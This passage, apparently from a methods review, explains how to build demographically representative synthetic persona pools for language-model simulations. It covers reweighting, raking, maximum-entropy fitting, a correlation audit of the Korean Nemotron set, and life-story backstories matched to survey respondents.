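| Belgium | 1.2 million | 300,000 |
| South Korea | 1 million | 7 million |
| United States | 1 million | 6 million |
| Japan | 1 million | 6 million |
| Brazil | 1 million | 6 million |
| France | 1 million | 6 million |
| El Salvador | 148,000 | 1 million |
| Singapore | 148,000 | 888,000 |
| Vietnam | 100,000 | 600,000 |

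NVIDIA usually counts each description as a persona, so six or seven "personas" describe the same imagined person. The Belgian figures look different, probably because 300,000 people appear in four languages each. The number of records per country also isn't proportional to population. El Salvador has more records than Vietnam, for example, so a developer who combines countries has to weight them.

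No stage uses data on what people value, so a developer who wants value profiles has to add the values. According to Meyer and Corneil, the personality scores come from the same distribution for everyone, so a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old are equally likely to be very conscientious. The language model infers the rest. The lack of values data matters little for the collection's main use so far, which is adding variety to training data. For instance, NVIDIA uses the personas to simulate users in tool-use training, and the research institute Ai2 generated instruction-following examples from them.

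### How the reference table changes the result

Song and Hong measured how closely the million Korean records match official statistics on sex, age group and province. Their main reference date was April 2026, the latest month available when they did their main analysis in May 2026. The total variation distance from the resident register for that date was 1.81 points, so the share of any group defined by these three attributes is off by at most that much. The largest error for any single combination of the three was 0.15 points, for women aged 70 and over in Seoul.

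The same records were only 0.56 points away from the 2024 census of Korean nationals. A random draw of a million people from that census would often be about as far off.

| Reference | Distance before reweighting | Distance after raking |
|---|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | 1.81 points | 0.73 points |
| Register, January 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.68 points |
| Register, October 2024 | 0.83 points | 0.70 points |
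| Census, Korean nationals, November 2024 | 0.56 points | 0.54 points |

The date matters because South Korea is ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2 per cent of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.3 per cent in April 2026. They make up 15.2 per cent of the Nemotron set. Someone who checked only the April 2026 register might conclude that the generator underrepresents old people, when NVIDIA may have used an older table. The register moved by 1.60 points between those two months, more than twice the distance between the Nemotron set and the January figures.

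The distance also depends on how the population is defined. In autumn 2024 it was 0.56 points for nationals in the census, 0.83 for the register and 1.42 for all residents, including foreigners.

NVIDIA's documentation doesn't identify the tables, their dates or the definition of the population, so Song and Hong couldn't establish which reference it had used. The close match with the 2024 census doesn't show that NVIDIA used it, because they chose that census as the nearest of several candidates. A developer who publishes a pool should state the tables, their dates and the population definition, since the distance means little without them.

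Song and Hong then tried two kinds of reweighting. Cell weighting weights each record by its cell's official share divided by its share of the dataset, which removes the distance by construction. Raking matches only the totals for each attribute, and it reduced the dataset's distance from the April 2026 register to 0.73 points. Neither method needed extreme weights. For cell weighting, they ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, and the effective sample size fell by only about 0.2 per cent.

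Cell weighting fails when a cell that contains people in the real population has no records in the pool. When Song and Hong used single years of age instead of six age groups, 25 of the 2,754 cells were empty. The developer then has to merge neighbouring cells or use raking instead. Both methods correct only the attributes they use, so errors in education, occupation and the written descriptions can remain.

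Even the unweighted set is close enough for many purposes, since 1.81 points is the margin of error of a survey with about 2,900 respondents. The way the synthetic people answer is a larger risk.

### Opinions within each cell

Suppose a developer uses a pool to estimate how many people agree with a statement. Let *p*<sub>c</sub> be the real share of the population in cell *c*, and *P*<sub>c</sub> the proportion of real people in that cell who agree. Let *q*<sub>c</sub> and *Q*<sub>c</sub> be the same quantities for the synthetic pool. The error in the overall result has two parts:

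$$\sum_c q_c Q_c - \sum_c p_c P_c = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)P_c + \sum_c q_c (Q_c - P_c)$$

The first part comes from the wrong mix of people. It can't exceed the total variation distance, so for the Korean set it is at most 1.81 points, and cell weighting reduces it to zero. The second part comes from synthetic people answering differently from real people in the same cell. Census data can't correct it, because a census doesn't contain *P*<sub>c</sub>. If agreement is 10 points too high in every cell, the total will be 10 points too high even if the cell shares are exactly right.

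*MetaPersona* (2026) shows how large the second part can be. The researchers compared four ways of building personas on the same demographic base. When they used GPT-5.2 to simulate people's scores on a misinformation test, which ran from 0 to 1, personas with only demographics were off by 0.248 on average, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out. The researchers' own method, which draws on social science findings, reduced this to 0.118. The mix of people was the same, so it can't explain the difference. Ignoring direction, the average error for the demographics-only personas was 0.257, barely more than 0.248, so nearly all the error ran in one direction and reweighting could hardly have removed it.

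Surveys of real people have a similar problem, because weighting by demographic attributes reduces bias only to the extent that those attributes explain people's answers. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced systematic bias.

Song and Hong call demographic alignment necessary but not sufficient for valid responses. "Necessary" is a little strong for any single question, because if young and old people agree on the answer, their proportions in the pool make no difference. But a pool of value profiles has to work for many questions, and the groups will disagree on some of them.

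The opinions within each stratum have to come from real people. A developer can take the size of each stratum from the census, then build its profiles from the answers of value survey respondents of the same sex, age group and region. The size of the survey limits how narrow the strata can be. With 1,500 respondents and 204 strata, each stratum would have about seven people on average, and far fewer in small provinces, so the developer will usually need broader strata for values than for demographics.

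## Estimating joint distributions when only the totals are known

When no published table combines the attributes a developer needs, such as age, education and occupation, the developer has to use the separate totals to estimate how many people have each combination. These estimates can be very inaccurate.

### What the totals rule out

Totals limit how far two groups can overlap, even though they don't fix the overlap. If the groups have shares *a* and *b*, the share *p* who belong to both must satisfy

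$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \le p \le \min(a,b)$$

The overlap between two groups can't be larger than the smaller group, and it has to be above zero only if their shares add up to more than 100 per cent. If 40 per cent of adults are under 40 and 35 per cent hold a degree, the share who are under 40 and hold a degree can be anything from 0 to 35 per cent. It would be 14 per cent if age and education were unrelated. Every value in that range matches the totals, so comparing a finished pool of profiles with the totals can't show whether its combinations of traits are right. The range is narrow only when at least one group is very large or very small. If one group includes 90 per cent of adults and another includes 80 per cent, between 70 and 80 per cent must be in both.

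### Raking a seed sample

To narrow the range, the developer needs a seed, which is a sample that records both attributes for each person, such as a microdata file or a survey. The seed's totals don't have to be right, because raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, rescales the seed until its totals match the published ones.

Suppose a seed sample has 100 people, half of them under 40. The target is 40 per cent, so the first step multiplies the younger group by 0.8 and the older group by 1.2. This leaves 36 people with degrees when the target is 35, so the second step multiplies graduates by 35/36 and everyone else by 65/64. That step moves the age totals slightly off target, so the cycle starts again.

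| | Under 40, degree | Under 40, no degree | 40 and over, degree | 40 and over, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| After matching age | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 |
| After matching education | 23.33 | 16.25 | 11.67 | 48.75 |
| After matching age again | 23.58 | 16.42 | 11.59 | 48.41 |
| Final | 23.49 | 16.51 | 11.51 | 48.49 |

About 23.5 per cent of the population are young graduates, by this estimate. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is the target for row *i* and *w*<sub>j</sub> the target for column *j*, each cycle consists of two updates:

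$$x_{ij} \leftarrow x_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_k x_{ik}}, \qquad x_{ij} \leftarrow x_{ij}\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k x_{kj}}$$

Raking changes the totals but keeps the seed's odds ratio. In the seed, the odds of holding a degree are 30 to 20 (1.5) among younger people and 10 to 40 (0.25) among older people, so the odds ratio is 6. It is still 6 in the final table, because each update multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the odds ratio and cancels.

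The estimate is therefore only as good as the association in the seed. With the same totals, seeds with other odds ratios give very different answers:

| Odds ratio in the seed | Young graduates after raking |
|---|---|
| 1 (no association) | 14.0% |
| 2 | 17.8% |
| 6 | 23.5% |
| 20 | 28.4% |

A small seed adds uncertainty. With 100 respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for an odds ratio of 6 runs from about 2.5 to 15, so the raked share could be anywhere from 19 to 27 per cent. A larger sample narrows this interval but doesn't help if the seed comes from a country or decade where age and education were related differently.

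There is a sense in which raking makes the smallest possible change to the seed. Qian, Gangwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Generative Framework for Joint Households and Individuals Population Synthesis*, describe it as minimising relative entropy. Of all the tables with the required totals, raking finds the one with the lowest value of

$$D(x\,\|\,s) = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}\log\frac{x_{ij}}{s_{ij}}$$

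where *s* is the seed and both tables are written as shares. If every cell of the seed is equal, the result is the independent table, with 14 per cent young graduates. A developer who has no seed and draws each attribute separately has made the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

### Where raking breaks down

Raking only multiplies the number in each cell, so an empty cell stays empty. Some cells should be empty, such as the one for children with doctorates, but others are empty because the sample was small. To fix the latter, a developer can merge categories or put a small positive number in every cell that real people could occupy.

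In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem with a seed written by a language model. They asked GPT-4.1 for health survey records representing adults in Colorado and Mississippi, then raked the records to neighbourhood totals for age, race, sex, income and education. None of the records described a person without health insurance, and raking couldn't add any because it only changes how much each existing record counts.

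Conflicting totals cause a different failure. If one table implies that 23 per cent of adults are young graduates and another implies 26 per cent, no population fits both, and raking keeps moving between them. Totals for single attributes can't conflict if they all add up to the same population, because a table that treats the attributes as independent matches them all. Conflicts come from overlapping cross-tabulations or from sources that define the population differently.

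*ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 2020 US presidential election with a pool of about a million Twitter users. To draw voters in the right proportions, it raked five attributes in each state and the District of Columbia. The totals for gender, age and race came from the Census Bureau, and those for ideology and party came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The five attributes have 18 categories, which makes 918 totals across the 51 areas. In most cases the algorithm didn't converge, although 888 of the 918 totals came within 5 per cent of their targets.

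Since these are all single-attribute totals, there are two likely explanations. One is that some cells are empty, because five attributes give 480 combinations per state and a national survey usually has fewer respondents than that in a state. The other is that the totals don't add up to the same number. The Census Bureau treats Hispanic origin separately from race, so shares for White, Black, Asian and Hispanic voters can sum to more than 100 per cent.

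Whether 888 matches out of 918 is good enough depends on which totals failed to match and what the 5 per cent means. If it means percentage points, a group that makes up 4 per cent of a state's voters could be missing from the simulation and still count as a match. The simulation picked the right winner in 47 of the 51 areas, but this is weak evidence that the combinations were right, because most states vote predictably.

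The third problem is the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five categories each produce nearly 10 million combinations, almost all of which will be empty in any seed. Developers can avoid building the full table by raking the weights of individual records, but the more totals they add, the more each correction undoes earlier ones.

### Whole records and Bayesian networks

Drawing whole microdata records avoids estimating most combinations, but the developer still has to fit the records to small areas. Qian and colleagues describe methods that start with a random set of households and swap others in, keeping each swap that brings the set's totals closer to the area's known totals. The search is slow when there are many records to choose from. They also mention a 2006 attempt for parts of the United Kingdom in which researchers couldn't find enough people from ethnic minorities. Copying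 records also can't produce a combination missing from the sample, even though people with that combination may exist.

A Bayesian network, which is a type of probabilistic graphical model, can produce new combinations. The earlier attributes that each draw depends on are called its parents:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p\left(x_i \mid x_{\text{parents}(i)}\right)$$

*MatrAIx* uses this approach to draw 1,290 attributes per person, far too many for a joint table. It links two attributes only where a source directly reports how one depends on the other. English proficiency, for instance, depends on first language and region. This rule is careful, but most pairs of attributes have no such source, so they can be related only through other attributes that the network connects.

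The network may also miss the totals. *MatrAIx* starts from each value's overall share, adjusts it for the parents, rules out impossible combinations and rescales the result to sum to one. Suppose the overall share with a degree is 35 per cent, and the adjustment doubles the weight of a degree for people under 40 but leaves it unchanged for older people. Then 52 per cent of the younger group get degrees, and the overall share rises to about 42 per cent. To keep the total at 35 per cent, the adjustment would have to lower the share among older people, which is hard to arrange when an attribute has several related parents. Qian and colleagues cite studies that raked a network's output afterwards for this reason. For its release of a million records, *MatrAIx* selected synthetic people so that the whole set roughly matched published figures for age, region, gender identity and urban or rural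 residence. It doesn't claim that the set represents the joint distribution of all 1,290 attributes.

### Maximum-entropy fitting

Pachet and Zucker (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Relaxation of Multi-Way Cardinality Constraints for Synthetic Population Generation*, fit all the targets at once. A target can be the share of people with one attribute or with a combination of two or three, such as women under 40 in Paris. Let *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) be 1 if person *x* fits description *j* and 0 otherwise, and let α<sub>j</sub> be the target share. Of all the distributions that meet the targets on average, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. It always has the form

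$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_j \lambda_j f_j(x)\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. There is one number λ<sub>j</sub> for each target, and fitting raises it if too few people match the description and lowers it if too many do. Attributes that no target connects come out independent, so the method still needs cross-tabulations or a survey to supply the associations.

A second version is meant for totals that conflict. It minimises

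$$-H(p) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j w_j\left(\mathbb{E}_p[f_j]-\alpha_j\right)^2$$

where *H* is entropy, 𝔼<sub>p</sub>[*f*<sub>j</sub>] is the share of people who match description *j* under *p*, and β sets how much a missed target costs. The weights *w*<sub>j</sub> let a developer trust some targets more than others, for example a census total more than a cross-tabulation from a small survey. Conflicting totals then lead to a compromise instead of an endless cycle.

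Pachet and Zucker tested only the first version. They took their targets from a 2024 US opinion survey with 5,626 respondents and compared the method with raking. The table shows the average error in some of their tests, as a fraction of the target.

| Attributes | Largest combination in the targets | People drawn | Maximum entropy | Raking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two | 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.030 |
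| 12 | Three | 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 20 | Three | 10,000 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 28 | Three | 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.092 |
| 40 | Three | 100,000 | 0.061 | 0.214 |

Raking is simpler than maximum entropy and does as well or better with few attributes and plenty of people. Maximum entropy did better in every comparison with 28 or more attributes. The targets all came from one survey, so they were consistent with each other, but targets that a developer takes from a census and two surveys may not be. The errors were measured only on the combinations that served as targets. The paper is also unclear about how the largest models were fitted. It describes computing probabilities for every possible combination, but even 40 yes-or-no attributes would give more than a trillion combinations.

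### Letting a language model fill in the rest

A language model can add any attribute to any record without a seed, a table or a target. The associations between attributes then come from the model, and the evidence so far suggests that they are too strong.

*Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026) gave two models the background characteristics of 2,000 European Social Survey respondents and had them generate 19 further values for each respondent, such as trust, political attitudes and income. It then compared how these values correlated within each country to how the real answers did. The table shows the average strength of the correlations, ignoring sign.

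| | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, one person per request | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ten people per request | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, one person per request | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ten people per request | 0.60 |

Correlations were nearly twice as strong as in reality even when the models wrote one person at a time. Requesting ten people at once exaggerated them further, because the model's context included the people it had already written. To confirm the cause, Robinson supplied nine people's answers and had the model write the tenth. In the first version, people with a higher body mass index sat for longer each day, and in the second, he re-paired the same numbers so that they sat for less time. Across many runs, the correlation between body mass index and sitting time among Qwen's new people was 0.96 after the first version and −0.67 after the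 second.

The models did get the order of the correlations between attributes broadly right, from strongest to weakest. The distribution of each single answer was closer to the real one with ten people per request, so a developer who checked only these distributions would have chosen the setting that reproduced the relationships between attributes less accurately.

Raking can't repair this, since it preserves the associations in the seed. If a model writes the seed in the worked example and produces an odds ratio of 20 instead of 6, the share of young graduates will be 28.4 per cent instead of 23.5, even though the totals will still match. Anderson and colleagues requested 75 records at a time, so their seeds may well have had this problem.

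Their results varied by subject. In Colorado, neighbourhood rates of insurance coverage correlated at 0.59 with official estimates when the seed was a real survey, but at only 0.22 when it was Gemini's records and −0.08 when it was GPT-4.1's. For the share of people in fair or poor health, the models did nearly as well as the survey (0.74 and 0.77, against 0.83), and in Mississippi both did slightly better. Anderson and colleagues recommend using such data to supplement real surveys, not to replace them. A developer who has no other source for an attribute should at least ask the model for one person at a time and compare some of the resulting associations with real data.

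### The audit of the Korean Nemotron set

Bae's audit of June 2026 tested whether a large persona collection with good marginals also has the right combinations. The Korean Nemotron set was a natural choice because NVIDIA's documentation states its independence assumptions about occupation. Bae compared six combinations with Korean official statistics, using Cramér's V to measure how strongly the attributes in each are related. For a table of *n* people with *r* rows and *c* columns,

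$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,c-1)}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{i,j}\frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

where *O*<sub>ij</sub> is the actual count in a cell and *E*<sub>ij</sub> is the count expected if the attributes were unrelated. V is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible. The raked table of age and education has a V of 0.41. Bae used a version with a small correction for table size, and flagged a combination if the synthetic V was less than 0.7 times the reference.

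| Combination | Nemotron | Reference | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 | Flagged, but depends on coding |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 | Flagged |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 | Failed |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 | Passed |
| Birth year, sex and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 | Passed (control) |
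| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 | Passed (control) |

The set has too many women in male-dominated jobs. Women make up 39.5 per cent of its managers, compared with 18.8 per cent in official data, and 29.3 per cent of its plant and machine operators, compared with 9.7 per cent. It has too few women in clerical work, where they are a slight majority.

Field of study has little effect on occupation in the Nemotron set. In a Korean graduate survey, 83 per cent of education graduates work in professional jobs, compared with only 40 per cent in the set. The survey covers recent graduates and the set covers all ages, so some difference is expected. But the gaps Bae checked didn't shrink when he restricted the comparison to synthetic graduates aged 23 to 26.

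The military figures are the clearest failure. South Korea conscripts young men, and Bae estimates that 26 to 29 per cent of those aged 19 to 22 are on active duty. In the Nemotron set, the share is 1.1 per cent for men aged 19 to 25 and peaks at 1.7 per cent for men in their early thirties. Reweighting is not a practical fix, because each of the few young soldiers would need a weight of 20 or more.

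Bae chose the two controls in advance as combinations the set should reproduce correctly, and it did. Old-fashioned first names are common among people born before 1950 and rare among the young, as in reality, and no share for sex and marital status is off by more than 2.9 percentage points. NVIDIA may have taken these combinations directly from official tables. If so, the controls show that the audit can detect a correct association, but not that the software can produce one by itself.

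A combination can also pass despite large errors, because V measures how strong an association is, not where it lies. The labour force combination passed even though the share in the labour force is 16 points too high for men aged 19 to 29 and about 13 points too low for people aged 60 and over. Part of the error for young people arises because Bae counted job-seekers as outside the labour force, while the official figures include them.

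The verdict on sex and occupation depends on how occupations are coded. The set describes them in free text, with 2,120 different labels, which Bae sorted into nine official classes using automatic rules. That gave the ratio of 0.58. He then reviewed 757 labels by hand. Building security guards, for example, officially belong with elementary occupations, but the automatic coding had put them in services. With the reviewed codes, the ratio rose to between 0.71 and 0.73, just above the 0.7 threshold, but the surplus of women in male-dominated jobs remained. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Bae was the only reviewer and could see the automatic codes as he worked, so the size of the gap deserves more attention than whether the ratio passes the threshold.

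These errors carry over to anything built on the set. Bae trained a simple model on it to predict occupation from sex, age and education. The predictions matched held-out Nemotron records almost exactly, but for 816 real workers in a Korean survey, the predicted mix of occupations differed from the actual mix by 16 points in total variation distance. The US set has similar problems. For example, its share of women among construction labourers is 46.5 points too high.

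### Checking the combinations in a pool

A developer can check a pool in seven steps, most of which need only public tables:

1. List the combinations that matter for the pool's purpose, especially those on which people's values are likely to differ. Add any that the documentation describes as independent.
2. Find an official cross-tabulation for each, with the same population and a similar date. Keep at least one out of the fitting so that it can serve as a test.
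3. Before fitting, look for empty cells in the seed and for totals that add up to different numbers. After fitting, record how far each total is from its target, and list the worst misses by name.
4. Once the totals match, measure the total variation distance between the pool and each cross-tabulation. Song and Hong suggest two yardsticks: the distance a random draw of the same size would produce, and the distance between the official table and the independent one. For the age and education example the second is 19 points, so a pool that far away with a 14 per cent share of young graduates has lost the association completely.
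5. Compare Cramér's V in the pool and in the official table, then read the individual shares, because a correct V can hide errors that point in different directions.
6. Repeat the comparison with a second way of coding any free-text attribute, and include a combination that should pass.
7. Where no cross-tabulation exists, rake with several plausible seeds and report the range of results. If the range is too wide for the intended use, use broader strata that a published table does cover.

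## Adding written backstories

A pool with the right number of people of each kind can still give a model the same description for everyone with the same attributes, even though those people often disagree. A first-person backstory is one way to distinguish them.

### What a life story carries

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon et al., 2025) bases its case for backstories on psychologist Dan McAdams's theory of narrative identity. According to this theory, people make sense of their lives by joining their past, present and expected future into one continuing story, and that story shapes who they are. A person's story can therefore reveal values that a list of attributes leaves out.

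One narrator in their sixties recalls growing up poor with a mother who couldn't resist red roses at 29 cents a stem. The narrator would rather have had bread and milk, but didn't want to take the roses away from her. An attribute list would include only an age group and a low income. The story also suggests something about loyalty and what the narrator thinks money is for.

Memories in a real autobiography are evidence about the writer's opinions because the same life produced both. When a language model invents a backstory, it writes plausible memories and later gives opinions that fit the text so far, relying on connections between memories and opinions that it learned in training. Those connections may be accurate, since the training text includes many real people's accounts of themselves, but a developer can find out only by comparing the model's answers with those of real people.

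### Anthology

The roses come from Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They considered using real life stories, but found too few in public collections, and new interviews are expensive and hard to share without exposing the people in them. Their method, Anthology, has four steps:

1. A base model, meaning one that has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant, answers an open question beginning "Tell me about yourself". The researchers used OpenAI's davinci-002 and released about 10,000 stories.
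2. The researchers survey each story for its probable demographics. GPT-4o extracts age, income and education if the story mentions them. For everything else, Llama 3 reads the story and answers each demographic question 40 times, which gives a probability for each answer.
3. They match the stories to the respondents of a real survey.
4. A base model reads each matched story, followed by the respondent's real attributes, and answers the survey questions in order.

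The third step is an assignment problem. The weight of a pairing between respondent *i* and story *j* is the probability that the story's narrator has all of the respondent's traits, treating the traits as independent:

$$w_{ij} = \prod_l P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

Here *t*<sub>il</sub> is the respondent's trait on attribute *l* and *d*<sub>jl</sub> is the narrator's. Suppose there are three stories. The narrator of story A is under 40 with probability 0.9 and has a degree with probability 0.6. For story B the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, and for story C they are 0.2 and 0.3. Three respondents then have these weights:

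| Respondent | Story A | Story B | Story C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Under 40, no degree | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 40 and over, no degree | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

Greedy matching gives each respondent the story with the highest weight. The first two both get story A, the third gets C, and nobody gets B. The total weight is 1.46. Maximum-weight matching uses each story at most once. If the first respondent keeps A, the second has to take B and the total is 1.20. The best solution gives B to the first respondent and A to the second, for a total of 1.32. The Hungarian algorithm finds this solution without trying every combination. Greedy matching fits the respondents better but uses fewer distinct stories.

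Moon and colleagues tested the method on three waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a representative survey of US adults. Wave 34 covered food and biomedical issues, wave 92 politics, and wave 99 artificial intelligence and human enhancement. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, with greedy matching for the stories.

| | Wave 34 | Wave 92 | Wave 99 |
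|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, attributes as sentences | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, attributes as questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B, matched story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, attributes as sentences | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, attributes as questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, matched story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
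| Two random halves of the real respondents | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

On Llama, stories reduced the distance by 3 to 10 per cent compared with the better of the two lists. On Mixtral, they did worse than the list of sentences in two of the three waves. For all the methods, the distance remained well above that between two halves of the real sample.

The researchers also compared how answers to different questions correlate, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between two correlation tables. On wave 34 with Llama, this difference was 1.07 for the stories, 1.11 for the better list and 0.42 for the two halves of the real sample. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a person's answers are with each other, was 0.71 for the stories, 0.68 for the better list and 0.78 for real people.

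The paper's headline gains are larger, at up to 18 per cent for the distance and 27 per cent for the correlations. The same two figures appear in its comparison of greedy matching with random matching, so they seem to measure the benefit of matching stories well rather than of having stories. With random matching, Llama's distance on wave 34 was 0.270, worse than with either list, so a story that doesn't fit the person's attributes can be worse than no story.

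The gains also depend on using a base model. With the assistant version of Llama-3-70B, the distance on wave 34 was 0.413 with stories and 0.422 with the better list, and GPT-3.5 did worse with stories than with a list. These are older models, but developers usually give value profiles to assistants, so pasting a life story into a system message may not help. A developer could instead have a base model answer a value survey as each narrator, then turn the answers into a short profile.

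### Interview-style stories

Kang and colleagues replaced the single question with ten from the American Voices Project, an oral history project. A base model answers them one at a time, with its earlier answers in context, and the resulting stories average about 2,100 words. A second model rejects answers that contradict earlier ones or contain stray code, editor's notes or other speakers. The pool has about 40,000 stories.

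They used base models here too, because assistant models tend to write the same few life stories. In their example, an assistant wrote about a software engineer from Seattle who runs half-marathons, mentors at a coding bootcamp and plays guitar in an indie band.

Kang and colleagues went beyond the narrators' own opinions and tested how supporters of the two main US parties see each other. One measure, the hostility gap, is the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate it on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table shows the average of the Democratic and Republican gaps.

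| Base model | Best attribute list | Anthology story | Interview-style story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The real gap is 1.62, so every method made partisans too mild. Both kinds of story beat the lists, but the longer stories clearly beat Anthology on only two of the five models. In a separate test with Mistral-Small, rejecting faulty answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41 per cent for Democrats and 54 per cent for Republicans. Some of that gain may come from removing code and other debris rather than contradictions.

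Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour instead of opinions in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. Simulated partisans played games in which they chose how much money to give or entrust to a supporter of either party. The researchers compared the resulting favouritism with human studies, using three base models and three kinds of attribute list. Interview-style stories came closest to the human figure in 21 of 24 comparisons. This is the best evidence for long stories so far, because no interview question was about sharing money.

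However, the interview includes questions about political views, race and vaccination. A narrator's description of their politics gives the model much more information than a party label, and a short statement of the same views might work as well as 2,100 words of biography.

*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) puts 34,907 of these stories on a web platform where researchers can build a survey and choose a target population without programming. One mode ranks stories by how likely they are to fit the chosen group. Another uses maximum-weight matching to fill a quota for each group, for up to 50 people. With the small base model Llama-3.1-8B and greedy matching, the distances on the three Pew waves were 0.147, 0.218 and 0.139. These are 37, 37 and 23 per cent lower than with the better attribute list on the same model, a much larger advantage than the original Anthology stories had.

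Yu and colleagues also tested an assistant model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 49 pairs of cartoon captions. Adding backstories raised the average share of the model's votes for the caption people preferred from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent. This suggests that backstories can influence an assistant model, though taste in captions is weak evidence about values.

### Stories from real posts

*Synthia* bases its backstories on real people's posts instead of an open question. Its researchers collected posts by about 650,000 users of the social network Bluesky, keeping English-language accounts with 100 to 1,000 posts over two years. They relied on the posts being public instead of asking each user for permission. For a random sample of about 3,000 users, they removed names and links and had Gemma-3-27B turn each user's posts into a first-person life story.

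*Synthia* then matched the stories to Pew respondents as Anthology did, and repeated the comparison with three models inferring demographics and three answering the survey. Real posts made almost no difference on wave 34, where both sets of stories had an average distance of 0.35, but they helped on wave 99, where the average was 0.38 for *Synthia* and 0.43 for Anthology.

The researchers also had a language model look for contradictions. It found at least one in 63 per cent of the Anthology stories, 18 per cent of those based on posts and 4 per cent of a set of human-written personas. The model agreed with human annotators only 69 per cent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. One passage it flagged in an Anthology story says that *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* came out around the same time, which is a factual error rather than a contradiction in someone's life.

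*Synthia* attributes much of its advantage to this consistency, but its results don't fit that explanation well. On wave 34, having far fewer contradictions brought almost no gain. In a preliminary test, the human-written personas were the most consistent but had the largest distance on wave 99 (0.58).

A story based on a real person may not be entirely true either. The researchers split 250 stories into single claims and checked each against the user's posts. The posts supported 58 per cent of claims when the generator had fewer than 20 posts, and 75 per cent when it had more than 200. The remaining claims had no support in the posts or conflicted with them.

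### Matched to a population, true of nobody

Anthology matches stories to respondents by demographics, then adds each respondent's real attributes to the text. The pool's demographics are right because the developer wrote them in. This process provides no evidence that the narrator's memories or values are those of any real person, and more generated detail can push the pool's opinions further from real ones.

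Matching may favour stereotypes. A story gets a high weight when a model can easily tell which group the narrator belongs to, so an older rural man's story will get a low weight if it reads like a young city-dweller's. Yu and colleagues warn that the inferred attributes may contain errors and stereotypical associations.

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) matches on answers instead. It first favours personas whose answers are common among real people but rare in the pool, then pairs personas with human answers to minimise the total distance between them. This aligns the pool with real opinions on the questions used for matching, but a developer still needs other questions to test it. The stories are also still invented.

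Several checks would expose the problem. A developer can test the inferred demographics by running the same procedure on real autobiographies whose authors have reported their age, income and education. The developer can test whether the life stories are realistic by counting events that weren't used in matching, such as divorce, military service or unemployment, and comparing their frequency in each group with official figures. The developer can also delete every sentence that states an opinion and repeat the survey to see how much the rest of the story affects the answers.

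The most direct check uses two respondents with the same attributes. The developer has a model answer as the person in each respondent's matched story, then sees which answers are closer to the first respondent's own. If the first story is about that respondent, the answers based on it should be closer more often than chance. Invented stories shouldn't be expected to beat chance, because they were matched only on attributes that both respondents share. To pass, the stories must come from the respondents themselves, as in agents built from real interviews.

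## Measuring and correcting the bias the generator adds

Few developers can interview everyone in a pool, so a generator usually invents part of each profile. If the invented parts are biased in one direction, the pool is too, even when every profile has the right age, sex and region.

### How invented details shift the answers

Suppose 20 per cent of older men in a rural region volunteer for an environmental group. Of the volunteers, 60 per cent support a carbon tax, compared with 30 per cent of the other men, so overall support is 36 per cent. A generator designed to write vivid characters might make 70 per cent of its older rural men volunteers. A model that answers as these men will use the volunteering to infer their politics, so even if it reproduces both support rates exactly, it will put overall support at 51 per cent. Each profile is plausible, and checking the pool against census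 tables will not reveal the error.

As with census cells, a developer can split this error into two parts: error from the generator, which produces the wrong mix of details, and error from the answering model, which infers the wrong things from those details. In the example, the first part is 15 points and the second is zero.

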